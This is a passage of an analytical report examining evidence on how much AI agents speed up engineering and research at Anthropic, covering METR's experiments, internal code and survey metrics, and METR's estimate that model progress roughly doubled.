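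METR listed several ways to fix the design, and each has a drawback. Shorter experiments with higher pay would keep more people in, but a few intense days may not resemble normal work. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would stop people from withholding particular tasks, but even more developers would refuse to join. Giving everybody the same task would remove the choice of tasks, but it would also make the experiment much less realistic.

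### Time saved in agent transcripts

In February 2026 METR also tried a cheaper method that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. METR's Amy Deng analysed 5,305 Claude Code sessions that seven of the organisation's technical staff had run in January. For each person's work each day, she divided the time it would have taken without AI by the time the person had spent on it.

She measured the time spent by splitting the day into ten-minute windows and counting those in which the person had typed at least one message. Each window counted only once, even if the person was running several agents. For the time without AI, a language model read a condensed transcript of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful results. It was told to ignore failed attempts, abandoned plans and time spent setting up agents.

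Time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person. Deng treats these figures as soft upper limits on the true gain in productivity. The model's estimates were higher than human ones in most of the 34 cases where she could compare them. They were typically within a factor of two or three of the human estimates, which is accurate enough to distinguish a tenfold saving from a hundredfold one, but not a twofold saving from a fourfold one.

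The sessions also leave out everything people did without Claude Code. Deng gives the example of a researcher who codes with AI for four hours, four times as fast as by hand, and spends another four hours in meetings. Her eight hours of work would have taken 20 without AI, so she is 2.5 times as fast overall, not four times.

The employee with the largest saving ran at least 2.3 main agents at a time on average, while the others ran between 1.05 and 1.5. This suggests a weakness in METR's earlier experiments, which measured how long developers took to do one task at a time. If a developer does three tasks in parallel in the time she used to need for one, an experiment that times each task separately can miss most of the gain. But the extra tasks may matter less. In one check of eight pull requests, about 47% of the estimated manual work was for things the employee wouldn't have done without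 AI.

METR later distinguished three measures of the gain from AI: on old tasks, on new tasks, and in value. These can differ widely. In a hypothetical example, a developer used to spend her whole 40-hour week on important work. AI doesn't speed up that work, but it lets her build minor tools ten times as fast as by hand, so she now spends half the week on important work and half on minor tools. She gains nothing on old tasks. Her new week's output would have taken 220 hours by hand, which is a 5.5-fold gain on new tasks. If an hour of building minor tools by hand is worth 15% as much as an hour of important work, the value of her week has risen only 1.25-fold. Anthropic's count of code is closest to the measure on new tasks, because it includes whatever engineers now choose to build.

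Deng asked several of her colleagues how much faster they had worked on particular days, and every answer was below the figure she had calculated. In the 2025 trial, by contrast, developers' impressions had been too high. One therefore can't correct every self-report downwards by a standard amount. The low answers don't show that people now underestimate how much AI speeds them up, since Deng had good reasons to think her own figures were too high.

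She also compared the estimated hours of hand-work with the number of lines of code that one employee committed, counting both added and deleted lines. The number of lines explained about 46% of the day-to-day variation in estimated hours. Adding the number of issues the employee had handled raised this by only about 1.4 percentage points.

A line count therefore contains some information about how much work somebody got done, but over half of the variation had other sources. Lines differ in difficulty, some code never gets committed, and people often commit code on a later day than they wrote it. Even the 46% may be too high, because the model that estimated the hours was given the code changes, and its estimates may have been higher on some days partly because there was more code.

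The comparison also covers one person in one month, with the same tools throughout. In that month, days with more lines tended to be days with more work. Interpreting the 45-fold figure requires knowing whether a line in 2026 represents as much work as a line in 2024, and this comparison can't establish that.

### Two models on one task

METR's newest experiment avoids the refusals by giving every participant AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing AI model, usually on a small set of examples, and is ordinary work at an AI company.

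People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The researchers describe the study as a pilot of the method. Like Kwa's estimate, it appeared in METR's *Notes*.

The fixed task avoids several problems with the second experiment. Participants can't withhold the tasks on which AI would help most, or drift toward tasks that suit agents. Everyone also works toward the same measurable goal, so longer code doesn't count as progress.

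The 1.8 is a ratio of times, and it doesn't mean that people achieved 1.8 times as much with the newer model. When progress slows towards the end, a small advantage in the result can look like a large saving of time. For example, suppose the script took 60 minutes to run at first, and people with Opus 4.6 got it down to 20 minutes after four hours of work and 18 after eight. Somebody with Fable 5 who reached 18 minutes after 4.4 hours would be 1.8 times as fast by this measure, even though people with Opus 4.6 were within two minutes of that result after four hours.

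A single task is also a narrow basis for conclusions about research. AI agents are well suited to making a script faster, because they can try a change, time the script and try again. Researchers also have to decide which scripts are worth running, which the experiment doesn't test.

Most importantly, nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so it can't show how much faster Fable 5 makes people compared with working without AI. The results are equally consistent with Fable 5 making people 2.7 times as fast at this task (if Opus 4.6 made them 1.5 times as fast) or nine times as fast (if Opus 4.6 made them five times as fast).

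If engineers used to spend half their time coding, the 45-fold figure requires at least a 22.5-fold rise in code per hour. The largest saving Deng calculated from the transcripts was 13-fold, and multiplying it by the pilot's 1.8-fold gain gives a rough total of about 23. To reach that, the average engineer at Anthropic would have to match the METR employee who relied most on parallel agents, at a level Deng considers an upper limit, and also get the whole gain from the pilot. That isn't impossible for a company that builds these tools, but 45 would be much easier to reach if some of the increase came from longer code or a wider count.

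### A company where everyone uses AI

METR's original design could in principle work at Anthropic. The company could forbid Claude on a random half of its engineers' tasks for a month and time both halves. This would be costly and unpopular, and it would answer a different question from the one the 45-fold figure raises: how much time engineers would lose if they had to work without AI now.

An engineer who has directed agents for a year is out of practice at writing code by hand, and agents have written much of the code she would have to change. Suppose a task took her ten hours in 2024, takes one hour with agents in 2026, and would take 15 hours in 2026 without them. An experiment comparing her work with and without agents in 2026 would show a 15-fold gain, though she is only ten times as fast as she was in 2024. The more a company reorganises its work around AI, the more such an experiment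 overstates the improvement since before AI.

Engineers in one company also affect each other's speed. If half of them have agents and produce far more code, the other half have to review some of it, which leaves them less time for their own tasks. A comparison of the two groups would then overstate AI's benefit to the company as a whole. It could also understate the benefit if engineers without agents use tools that their colleagues' agents have built. Experiments on open-source developers in separate projects mostly avoid these effects, so they can't measure them.

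Comparing models, as in the pilot, is more practical because no one would have to go back to writing code by hand. When a new model is ready for internal use, Anthropic could give it to a random half of its teams a few weeks before the rest. Assigning whole teams rather than individual engineers would reduce the influence of one group on the other. The company could then compare how long the two halves take to finish projects they had defined beforehand, and how much code they merge. If code doubled with the new model but projects finished only a fifth sooner, Anthropic would have a direct estimate of how far its code count overstates the gain from that model.

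There would be few teams to compare, so only a large difference could be distinguished from chance. Anthropic also couldn't multiply the gains from successive models to estimate the total gain since 2024, unless it had measured each gain on similar work. By the time a new model arrives, engineers have already changed which tasks they consider worth doing.

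## Anthropic's other measures of its own work

Anthropic's published data on its own staff come from usage records, surveys and ratings by Claude, not from randomized experiments. Besides counting code, the company measured how long its agents worked, how much employees in other jobs got done, how much of its research Claude led, and how productive its engineers felt. Most of these measures have changed a lot since 2025, but none has changed by close to 45-fold.

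### Agents' hours and employees' hours

In their employment study, Wilmers and colleagues counted only interactive agents, which employees start and direct themselves, in the August ratio of six agent hours to one employee hour. According to Park's summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, agent hours include time spent generating text and using tools, but not waits of more than 30 minutes. They also include the hours of subagents, which an agent starts to do part of its work. Wilmers and colleagues estimated employees' hours by multiplying the number of employees by a 40-hour week.

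The ratio is sensitive to these choices. If employees worked 60 hours a week, it would be 4 to 1. An agent that works for two hours alongside nine subagents adds 20 hours to the total, even if one agent could have done the job alone. Counting shorter waits could change the ratio most. In interactive sessions, agents spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person, so if the six hours include waits of up to half an hour, agents may have been active for as little as 1.2 hours per employee hour.

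Agent hours don't measure output either. If a newer model finished the same jobs in half the time, the ratio would fall even though people got just as much done. The ratio in Anthropic's research organisation was 19 to 1, so researchers ran far more agents than other staff did, but they didn't necessarily get three times as much work out of them.

### The same employees before and after

Wilmers and colleagues measured output with one count for each job: commits for engineers, queries for data scientists, contracts for lawyers, deals for sales staff, hires for recruiters, and invoices for the accounts department. They indexed each count to its December 2025 level, set at 100, so the 5.1-fold rise in commits put engineers at about 510.

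Sales staff also closed more deals and lawyers processed more contracts. 华尔街见闻 doesn't give the size of these increases, but it reports two employees' estimates, both far below fivefold. An account executive thought Claude had automated about 20% of the routine work, such as drafting emails and updating customer records. Another employee used the time saved to hold 30% more customer meetings. A deal needs a customer's agreement, while an engineer's agents can make commits without waiting for anyone outside the company.

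Such counts can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. Anthropic's revenue surged over the same period, so a salesperson might have closed more deals with no agent at all. To separate the effect of agents from that of growth, Wilmers and colleagues followed individual engineers over time. They treated an engineer as an adopter from the first month in which she ran at least five agent sessions, and compared 192 adopters with 74 engineers who had not adopted. In simplified form, they fitted this equation:

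code added = the person's usual level + the month's general level + effect of adoption + everything else

If an engineer went from adding 100 lines a day before adopting agents to 300 afterwards, while non-adopters went from 80 to 120 over the same months, the equation would give the effect of agents as 160 lines a day, which is her increase of 200 minus their increase of 40. In the actual data, adopters' code rose by a large and statistically significant amount.

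The term for each person removes lasting differences in skill and working style, so the result can't come from Anthropic hiring more prolific engineers. The term for each month removes whatever affected everyone equally, such as a holiday or a company-wide deadline. Neither removes changes that happen to one person at a particular time. An engineer who moves from planning a product to building it may write more code and start using agents in the same month, and the estimate then includes the whole increase as an effect of the agents. Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that the timing of adoption wasn't random. The 74 non-adopters may also be a poor comparison group, because engineers who rarely use agents at a company so reliant on Claude may have jobs that involve little code.

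Another error can make the effect look too small. When people adopt at different times, the method compares late adopters partly with early ones. If the early adopters' output is still rising, the late adopters seem to gain less than they do.

The result is good evidence that agents led engineers to add more code. But it measures the amount of code, so it includes any extra lines written for the same functionality. It also measures the effect of starting to use agents. Five sessions a month is a low threshold, and an engineer who passed it in January could be running 50 times as many sessions by August.

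Wilmers and colleagues also checked the quality of the code by comparing agents' code with handwritten code that the same person had added to the same folder in the same month. They measured how much of the code was deleted within 90 days, how often a bug fix removed it, and how often the change was reversed outright. They also counted signs of shortcuts, such as "TODO" or "HACK" notes and comments that switch off automatic warnings. The rates of deletion and reversal did not differ significantly between the two.

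This is the most relevant evidence on how long Claude's code lasts at Anthropic, since most research on other agents covers open-source projects. Comparing code within the same directory prevents agents from looking better just because people give them easy parts of the codebase. But engineers may still write the hardest code in a directory themselves, which would make handwritten code look worse than it is.

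Revenue per employee comes closer to measuring value. In its fifth year, Anthropic earned two to four times as much per employee as Google and Meta did at the same age, adjusted for inflation. However, this compares Anthropic with other companies rather than with itself before it used agents, and strong demand for AI could produce a high figure even if its staff worked at an ordinary pace.

Outsiders cannot reproduce these results because Anthropic published totals and charts without the underlying data. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays a Guardian story in which outside researchers questioned the study's framing and the motives behind it, shortly before Anthropic's expected share listing.

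### Human attention as the limit

Wilmers and colleagues concluded that faster agents make "human attention the bottleneck for agent output". To show the scale of the problem, they calculated how long employees would take to read everything their agents produced in a week. They counted the tokens, or pieces of text, that Claude generated in interactive sessions, converted them at 0.75 words per token, and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute.

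*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the results by department. Reading would take an employee 12 hours a week in marketing and communications, 26 in legal, policy and trust, and 43 in finance and accounting. For non-technical staff as a whole, it would take about half the working week. In engineering and research, each person would have about 6.4 million words to read, which would take 424 hours, more than the 168 in a week. An engineer who read for ten hours a week would get through 2.4% of them.

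Nobody needs to read all of this, because much of an agent's output is probably code that tests can check, or intermediate steps that stop mattering once the task is finished. Engineers' limited attention constrains only the work that needs a person's judgement. The calculation is better evidence that engineers have to choose what to read than that they neglect work they should have read.

Choosing is difficult because agents don't signal urgency well. One engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as for help with a bleeding finger. Hochstein, who writes about software and complex systems, attributes this to the agents' poor understanding of what the engineer is doing and when an interruption is worthwhile. He also notes that Wilmers and colleagues don't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. That is a fair criticism of the 80%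 waiting time. A waiting agent costs the company little, so the waiting is a loss only if the agent would otherwise have done useful work.

Employees have responded by doing more meta-work, which includes monitoring agents, writing standing instructions for Claude, planning work for several agents and having one agent review another. One employee built an agent to sort other agents' requests. An automatic classifier was used to identify meta-work in 2,000 one-line summaries of chats. The share classified as meta-work rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, and was highest in infrastructure, at 29%.

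Bot Mutiny reports that employees spend 22% of their time managing agents, but the figure is a share of their interactive Claude sessions. The share of their working hours could be quite different, because employees also work without Claude and can do other things while a session runs.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that the median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year before. The company's growth explains some of this, but meeting time also rose 16% among technical staff who don't manage anyone. If agents had made discussion and planning as quick as coding, meetings would probably take less time. The increase fits the view that code and other work are complements.

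### The research that Claude led

Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* on 17 September 2026, a month before the employment study. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, places it a few days after Dario Amodei called on the leading AI companies to coordinate a slowdown. Anthropic proposed that such companies measure how much AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

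For the first measure, Anthropic rated its own work on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (凤凰网, 2026) describes the scale as running from AL0, where no AI is involved, through levels where AI assists, collaborates and leads, to AL5, where AI works entirely on its own. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise. Anthropic appears to mean this level by "leads", since only full autonomy is above it.

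By this standard, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90% and did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

To produce the rating, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks in model development from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how employees carried out each kind of task and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude model assigned the rating.

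Using a second model as judge guards against the first one's careless mistakes, but not against errors that both tend to make. If Claude generally overestimates the importance of what agents do, both models will. The records could also make agents' work look more important than it was, because an agent logs every step, while a researcher who changes the direction of a project over lunch may leave only a short message. Experienced researchers could check for this bias by rating a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

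The rise from under 1% to 26% may also make the change in Claude's role look sharper than it was, because a gradual improvement can move many tasks from collaborating to leading at the same time. For example, if the line between the two levels falls at two interventions, and researchers who used to step in three times during a typical task now step in once, every such task moves to the higher level.

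The 26% share also does not translate directly into speed. If the tasks Claude leads used to take 26% of researchers' time and now take none, while everything else takes as long as before, the same work takes 74% of the time, and researchers are 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. To make them four times as fast, Claude would also have to speed up the other 74% of the work about threefold. That is possible, since Claude takes part in nearly all of it, but the 26% is not evidence of how much time Claude saves there.

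Claude can write over 90% of a company's code while leading about a quarter of its research, because leading research involves more than writing code. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) illustrates this difference among Claude Code users in general. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the important decisions in each session, classified each as being about what to do or how to do it, and judged whether the user or Claude had made it. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how, so Claude can write all the code in such a session while a person remains in charge.

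Even the word "leads" can overstate the AI's role. Wheatley describes leading as AI making more consequential decisions, such as which direction to take AI research. But a task can reach AL4 even when a person decided it was worth doing, wrote the prompt and supervised the result. Choosing which tasks to do is a large part of a researcher's productivity, and a scale applied to one task at a time can leave out most of that.

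According to the September figures on oversight, an automatic system flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for closer examination. The roughly 50 with the highest priority, or one in 2,000, go to a person.

### What employees reported about themselves

For its December 2025 study, Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they reported using Claude in 59% of their work and thought it raised their productivity by 50%. They recalled that a year earlier they used it in 28% of their work and it raised their productivity by 20%. One in seven reported a current gain of more than 100%.

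For almost every kind of task, employees reported, on average, a modest time saving and a larger increase in output. But some people spent much more time on tasks when they used Claude, because they had to clean up or understand its code, or because they persisted with problems they would once have abandoned.

Employees also estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude, such as dashboards, extra tests and small repairs. Since they used Claude in 59% of their work, about 16% of all their work was new (0.59 × 0.27 ≈ 0.16). If these shares refer to output, a 50% gain in total output includes only about a 26% gain in the kinds of work they would have done anyway (1.5 × 0.84 = 1.26).

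More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work to Claude. Some may have meant work that needs no checking and others work that needs only a quick look, so the answers are hard to compare with each other or with the 26% that Claude later rated as work it led.

Anthropic surveyed staff again in March 2026, and the median respondent reported about four times as much output with AI. Both surveys gave lower numbers than the count of code. Lines per person were about 1.9 times the 2024 level in the summer of 2025, when employees reported a factor of 1.5, and 5.8 times that level in early 2026, when they reported a factor of four. Employees therefore seem to have partly discounted the extra code. But they could see how much code they were merging, so their impressions aren't independent of the count, and people in METR's first trial overestimated their speed even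 without such a count.

METR criticised Anthropic's use of a different staff survey in the company's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic argued in the report that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. It based this partly on a survey of employees who used Opus 4.6. METR replied that the results were weak evidence about the risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the survey's framing was a problem. METR's own research had also found that people give poorly calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no.

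A single missing answer matters when the sample is small and the claim is that nobody said yes. If 19 of 20 people say no and one doesn't reply, that person may be the one who would have disagreed. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could automate all of it. It recommended a larger sample, different framing, more detailed answer options and other kinds of evidence. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on evidence from outside the Risk Report, including its own tests of the model.

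In February Anthropic used a survey to argue that its AI was not yet too capable, whereas the fourfold figure suggests that AI already does a great deal. Most of METR's objections can apply in either case. For example, if a survey offers only "twice", "four times" and "eight times" as answers, someone who thinks the gain is threefold must pick a number that is too low or too high. Asking "How many times more do you produce?" also assumes an increase. The fourfold figure is a useful sign that employees noticed a much larger gain than in 2025, but it is too imprecise to show whether the true gain was fourfold or two and a half times.

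### How the results fit together

| Quantity | Period | Result | Who or what judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive agents' hours per employee hour | August 2026 | 6 | Usage records, with an assumed 40-hour week |
| Commits per engineer | December 2025 to mid-2026 | 5.1 times | Code records |
| Research and development led by Claude | August 2026 | 26%, up from under 1% in February | Claude |
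| Productivity with AI | August 2025 | 1.5 times | 132 employees |
| Output with AI | March 2026 | 4 times | Employees |

Some of the differences come from dates and baselines. The surveys took place seven months apart, and Anthropic's models improved a great deal in between. Employees compared their work with what they could do without AI, whereas the commit count starts in December 2025, when they already relied on Claude. The quantities also differ in kind, since agents' hours are an input to the work, commits are an intermediate output, and the 26% describes who directed the work.

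All five kinds of result can be true of one engineer. Suppose she used to finish four important tasks in a 40-hour week, with one commit each. She now finishes the same four, plus 12 small tools that she would not have built before. Her agents run for 240 hours, six times her own, and make 20 commits, five times as many as before. Claude leads four of the 16 tasks, or 25%. She says her output has quadrupled, which is correct if every task counts equally. But if a small tool is worth a quarter of an important task, her week is worth seven of the old tasks, or only 1.75 times as much as before.

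For her code to rise 45-fold as well, the average task would need about 11 times as many lines. METR's central estimate of verbosity is a factor of 1.83, so more verbose code alone would not be nearly enough. She would also have to finish many more than 16 tasks or take on tasks that need far more code, or her company would have to count code it used to leave out.

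## METR's outside assessment of Anthropic's pace

Anthropic collected all of the data in the previous section and chose to publish it. METR, which has no stake in the company, then examined some of Anthropic's internal records. On 5 November 2026, ten days after the prospectus, METR published an assessment of how much AI had accelerated research and development at Anthropic. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR's main published measure is the models' test scores, so the assessment offers a way to check the 45-fold figure without counting code.

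### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for data analysis.

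METR's team saw much more information than outsiders normally do. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list, which includes measurements from the main stages of training, the computing power used in each, benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's analyses of its own speed-up, and forecasts for a future model. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also mentions staffing data and employee surveys.

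Anthropic could still turn down individual requests. METR did not try the unreleased models and had not asked to. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

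Anthropic also had the right to remove any non-public information from the published text. METR reported that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress would be especially useful for interpreting the code count, because researchers improve models mainly by developing better algorithms.

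Anthropic said the details were redacted because they could help other AI developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

Readers therefore have to take part of the conclusion on trust. METR has earned some of that trust by criticising Anthropic's evidence before. It also criticised these redactions, while noting that doing so might lead companies to deny it access in future. Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, because METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it.

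### Many benchmarks on one scale

METR's main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI designed. A single benchmark (a fixed set of test problems for AI models) isn't very useful for tracking progress over several years, because early models fail nearly all of its problems and later ones solve nearly all of them. The index combines many benchmarks, easy and hard, into one score for each model.

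It does so by assuming that a model's score on a benchmark depends on how far the model's capability *C* exceeds the benchmark's difficulty *D*:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Here *a* describes how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get half the problems right. A computer then finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models' scores link their tests.

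The index has no natural unit, which matters for judging whether progress has doubled. Suppose a new model raises the score on some benchmark from 40% to 80%. That takes a small gain in capability if the problems are all about equally hard, but a much larger one if their difficulty varies widely. In the formula, the gain is 9 points when *a* is 0.2 and 18 when *a* is 0.1.

METR warned that the benchmarks Anthropic uses are increasingly saturated, so the newest models have little room left to improve on them. A rise from 97% to 99% implies about as large a gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 75%, so a few flawed questions can shift a strong model's place on the capability scale.

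The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not find a clear account of how the two indexes differ. His best guess was that Anthropic's has more coding and agent tasks, while progress in advanced mathematics has more influence on Epoch's. If he is right, AECI measures progress in the area where Anthropic's models are strongest.

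### A pace of about two

METR compared the growth of AECI scores since October 2025 with their growth from March 2024 until then.

| Analysis | Recent pace, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

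At 1.9 times the earlier pace, a year brings roughly two years of progress at the old rate. The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how difficulty is distributed. Brinsa reports that changing the assumption about difficulty produced the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The wider range is therefore a better guide to how much the benchmarks can establish.

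When METR included other developers' models, the result dropped to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR didn't choose between them. If the first is correct, Anthropic accelerated less than AECI suggests.

Including unreleased models, however, made a lasting change in pace look more likely. From public models alone, one can argue that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. METR placed the unreleased models on the timeline by the date when most Anthropic employees could use them. With these models included, Mowshowitz notes, the estimate rose to 1.9 from the 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic report on one of its models.

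The multiple of 1.9 may also overstate the recent speedup, because Anthropic's progress was comparatively slow in the earlier period, March 2024 to October 2025. If its normal pace was a fifth faster than its average over that period, for example, the multiple falls to about 1.6.

METR based its overall judgement on the benchmarks and other evidence, including some it could not publish. Most of the team put the pace in October 2026 at about twice the earlier pace. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks with checkable results. It is uncertain how far such gains carry over to work where people disagree about what a good result is.

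### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

A company's models can start to improve faster without AI doing any of the research. On its own index, Epoch AI found that improvement sped up by 90% in April 2024, around the time reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, began to appear and the leading companies turned to reinforcement learning. Claude wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's production code then. A near-doubling of the pace is therefore weak evidence by itself that coding agents caused it.

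METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train the models did not explain the recent acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

That figure is a subjective estimate. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR said it lacked decisive evidence about AI's role, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they now tried far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. The first account is consistent with extra code turning into extra research, but neither person could observe how the company would have done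 without AI.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted METR's two estimates into a single figure, that AI alone would make progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical pace. Simple arithmetic gives the same answer. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times the historical pace, and 2 divided by 1.2 is about 1.7.

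AI's share of the acceleration could be much smaller. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power for training, but researchers also need chips for their experiments. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share is below half if Anthropic expanded its supply of chips for experiments in step with its researchers' speed. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) suggests that some of the acceleration came from the same effort achieving more than before, for instance through reinforcement learning. On either view, a given rise in the pace of progress implies a smaller gain in researchers' output.

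In informal Slack polls, where Anthropic employees voted with emoji, the average answer in October was that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR gave the polls little weight. By Greenblatt's formula for algorithmic progress, a true 12-fold researcher uplift would make progress almost four times as fast, well above METR's central estimate. Employees may have been thinking mainly of tasks they give to Claude, or they may have overestimated the speedup.

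METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". This is consistent with Claude's own rating that it led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development in August. AI was still mostly helping people do research.

### What Anthropic said about a doubling

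Anthropic's public statements about its acceleration moved towards a factor of two over the year. In April 2026, in the report that accompanied Mythos Preview, it described its acceleration as "well short of" a sustained doubling due to AI. Kwa (2026) quotes another sentence from the report, in which Anthropic located the acceleration in "engineering execution rather than research judgment". If that was right, the amount of code would have risen much faster than research output, because code comes mostly from engineering execution.

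By August, the gap had narrowed. Anthropic wrote in its *Risk Report* (2026) that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR received, which gave a central estimate of just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

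METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The criticism is fair because the public wording, though accurate for a central estimate of 1.97, implied a clear gap when the uncertainty was many times larger than the 0.03 between the estimate and the threshold.

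In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the main assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, went further after reading it, concluding that Anthropic had crossed the threshold set in its policy. That threshold is capabilities progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with the acceleration plausibly due to AI. In its amended prospectus, Anthropic said only that it might cross the threshold imminently.

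The wording of the threshold leaves room for disagreement because METR compared the recent pace with Anthropic's average over about a year and a half, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace. If the two differ, a doubling by METR's measure may not be a doubling in the policy's sense. Cotra's reading is reasonable given METR's central estimates, but the ratio could be 1.3 or 3, so it is unclear whether it is above or below 2.

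### How 45 and 2 can both be true

Anthropic's engineers could have added 45 times as much code while its models improved only twice as fast. Even if all the code was useful, coding is only one part of research, which also needs computing power. Kwa and Greenblatt's formulas can be used to estimate how much more useful code it would take to double the pace of improvement.

Under Greenblatt's formula, a pace of 2 with unchanged computing power requires a researcher uplift of about 3.5. If researchers once spent half their time coding, Kwa's simplest formula squares that uplift, which means about 12.4 times as much useful code. Anthropic's count of 45 would then overstate the increase in useful code by a factor of about 3.6 (45 ÷ 12.4).

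An overstatement of this size would not be surprising. METR's central estimate is that verbosity accounts for a factor of 1.83. To explain the remaining factor of about two, roughly half of the remaining code would have to be worthless. Rush applies two discounts to the eightfold figure, which together reduce it by a factor of three.

But the result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes one part of the calculation and leaves the rest as it was.

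| Assumption | Researcher uplift needed | Increase in useful code | 45 divided by that increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of 2, all due to AI | 3.5 | 12 | 3.6 |
| Pace of 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 17 |
| Pace of 3 | 7.4 | 54 | 0.8 |
| Pace of 1.7 due to AI | 2.6 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| AI speeds up only algorithms, which are two thirds of progress | 5.3 | 28 | 1.6 |
| Cotra's estimate of current uplift | 10 | 100 | 0.45 |
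| Researchers once spent a third of their time coding | 3.5 | 44 | 1.0 |
| Researchers once spent 60% of their time coding | 3.5 | 8.2 | 5.5 |
| Code and other work are strong complements (σ = 0.5) | 3.5 | 29 | 1.6 |

A value below 1 in the last column means that even 45 times as much code, all of it useful, would not fully explain the pace, so some of the acceleration would have to come from AI's help with other work. Cotra's estimate of a tenfold uplift produces such a value. If she is right, the code count is no evidence that any of the code was surplus, although some of it surely was.

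The share of time that researchers once spent coding matters as much as the pace. If that share was one third instead of one half, a 45-fold increase in useful code produces almost exactly a doubling, with no waste. Kwa's figure of one half was a rough median of people's guesses, so one third is well within the plausible range.

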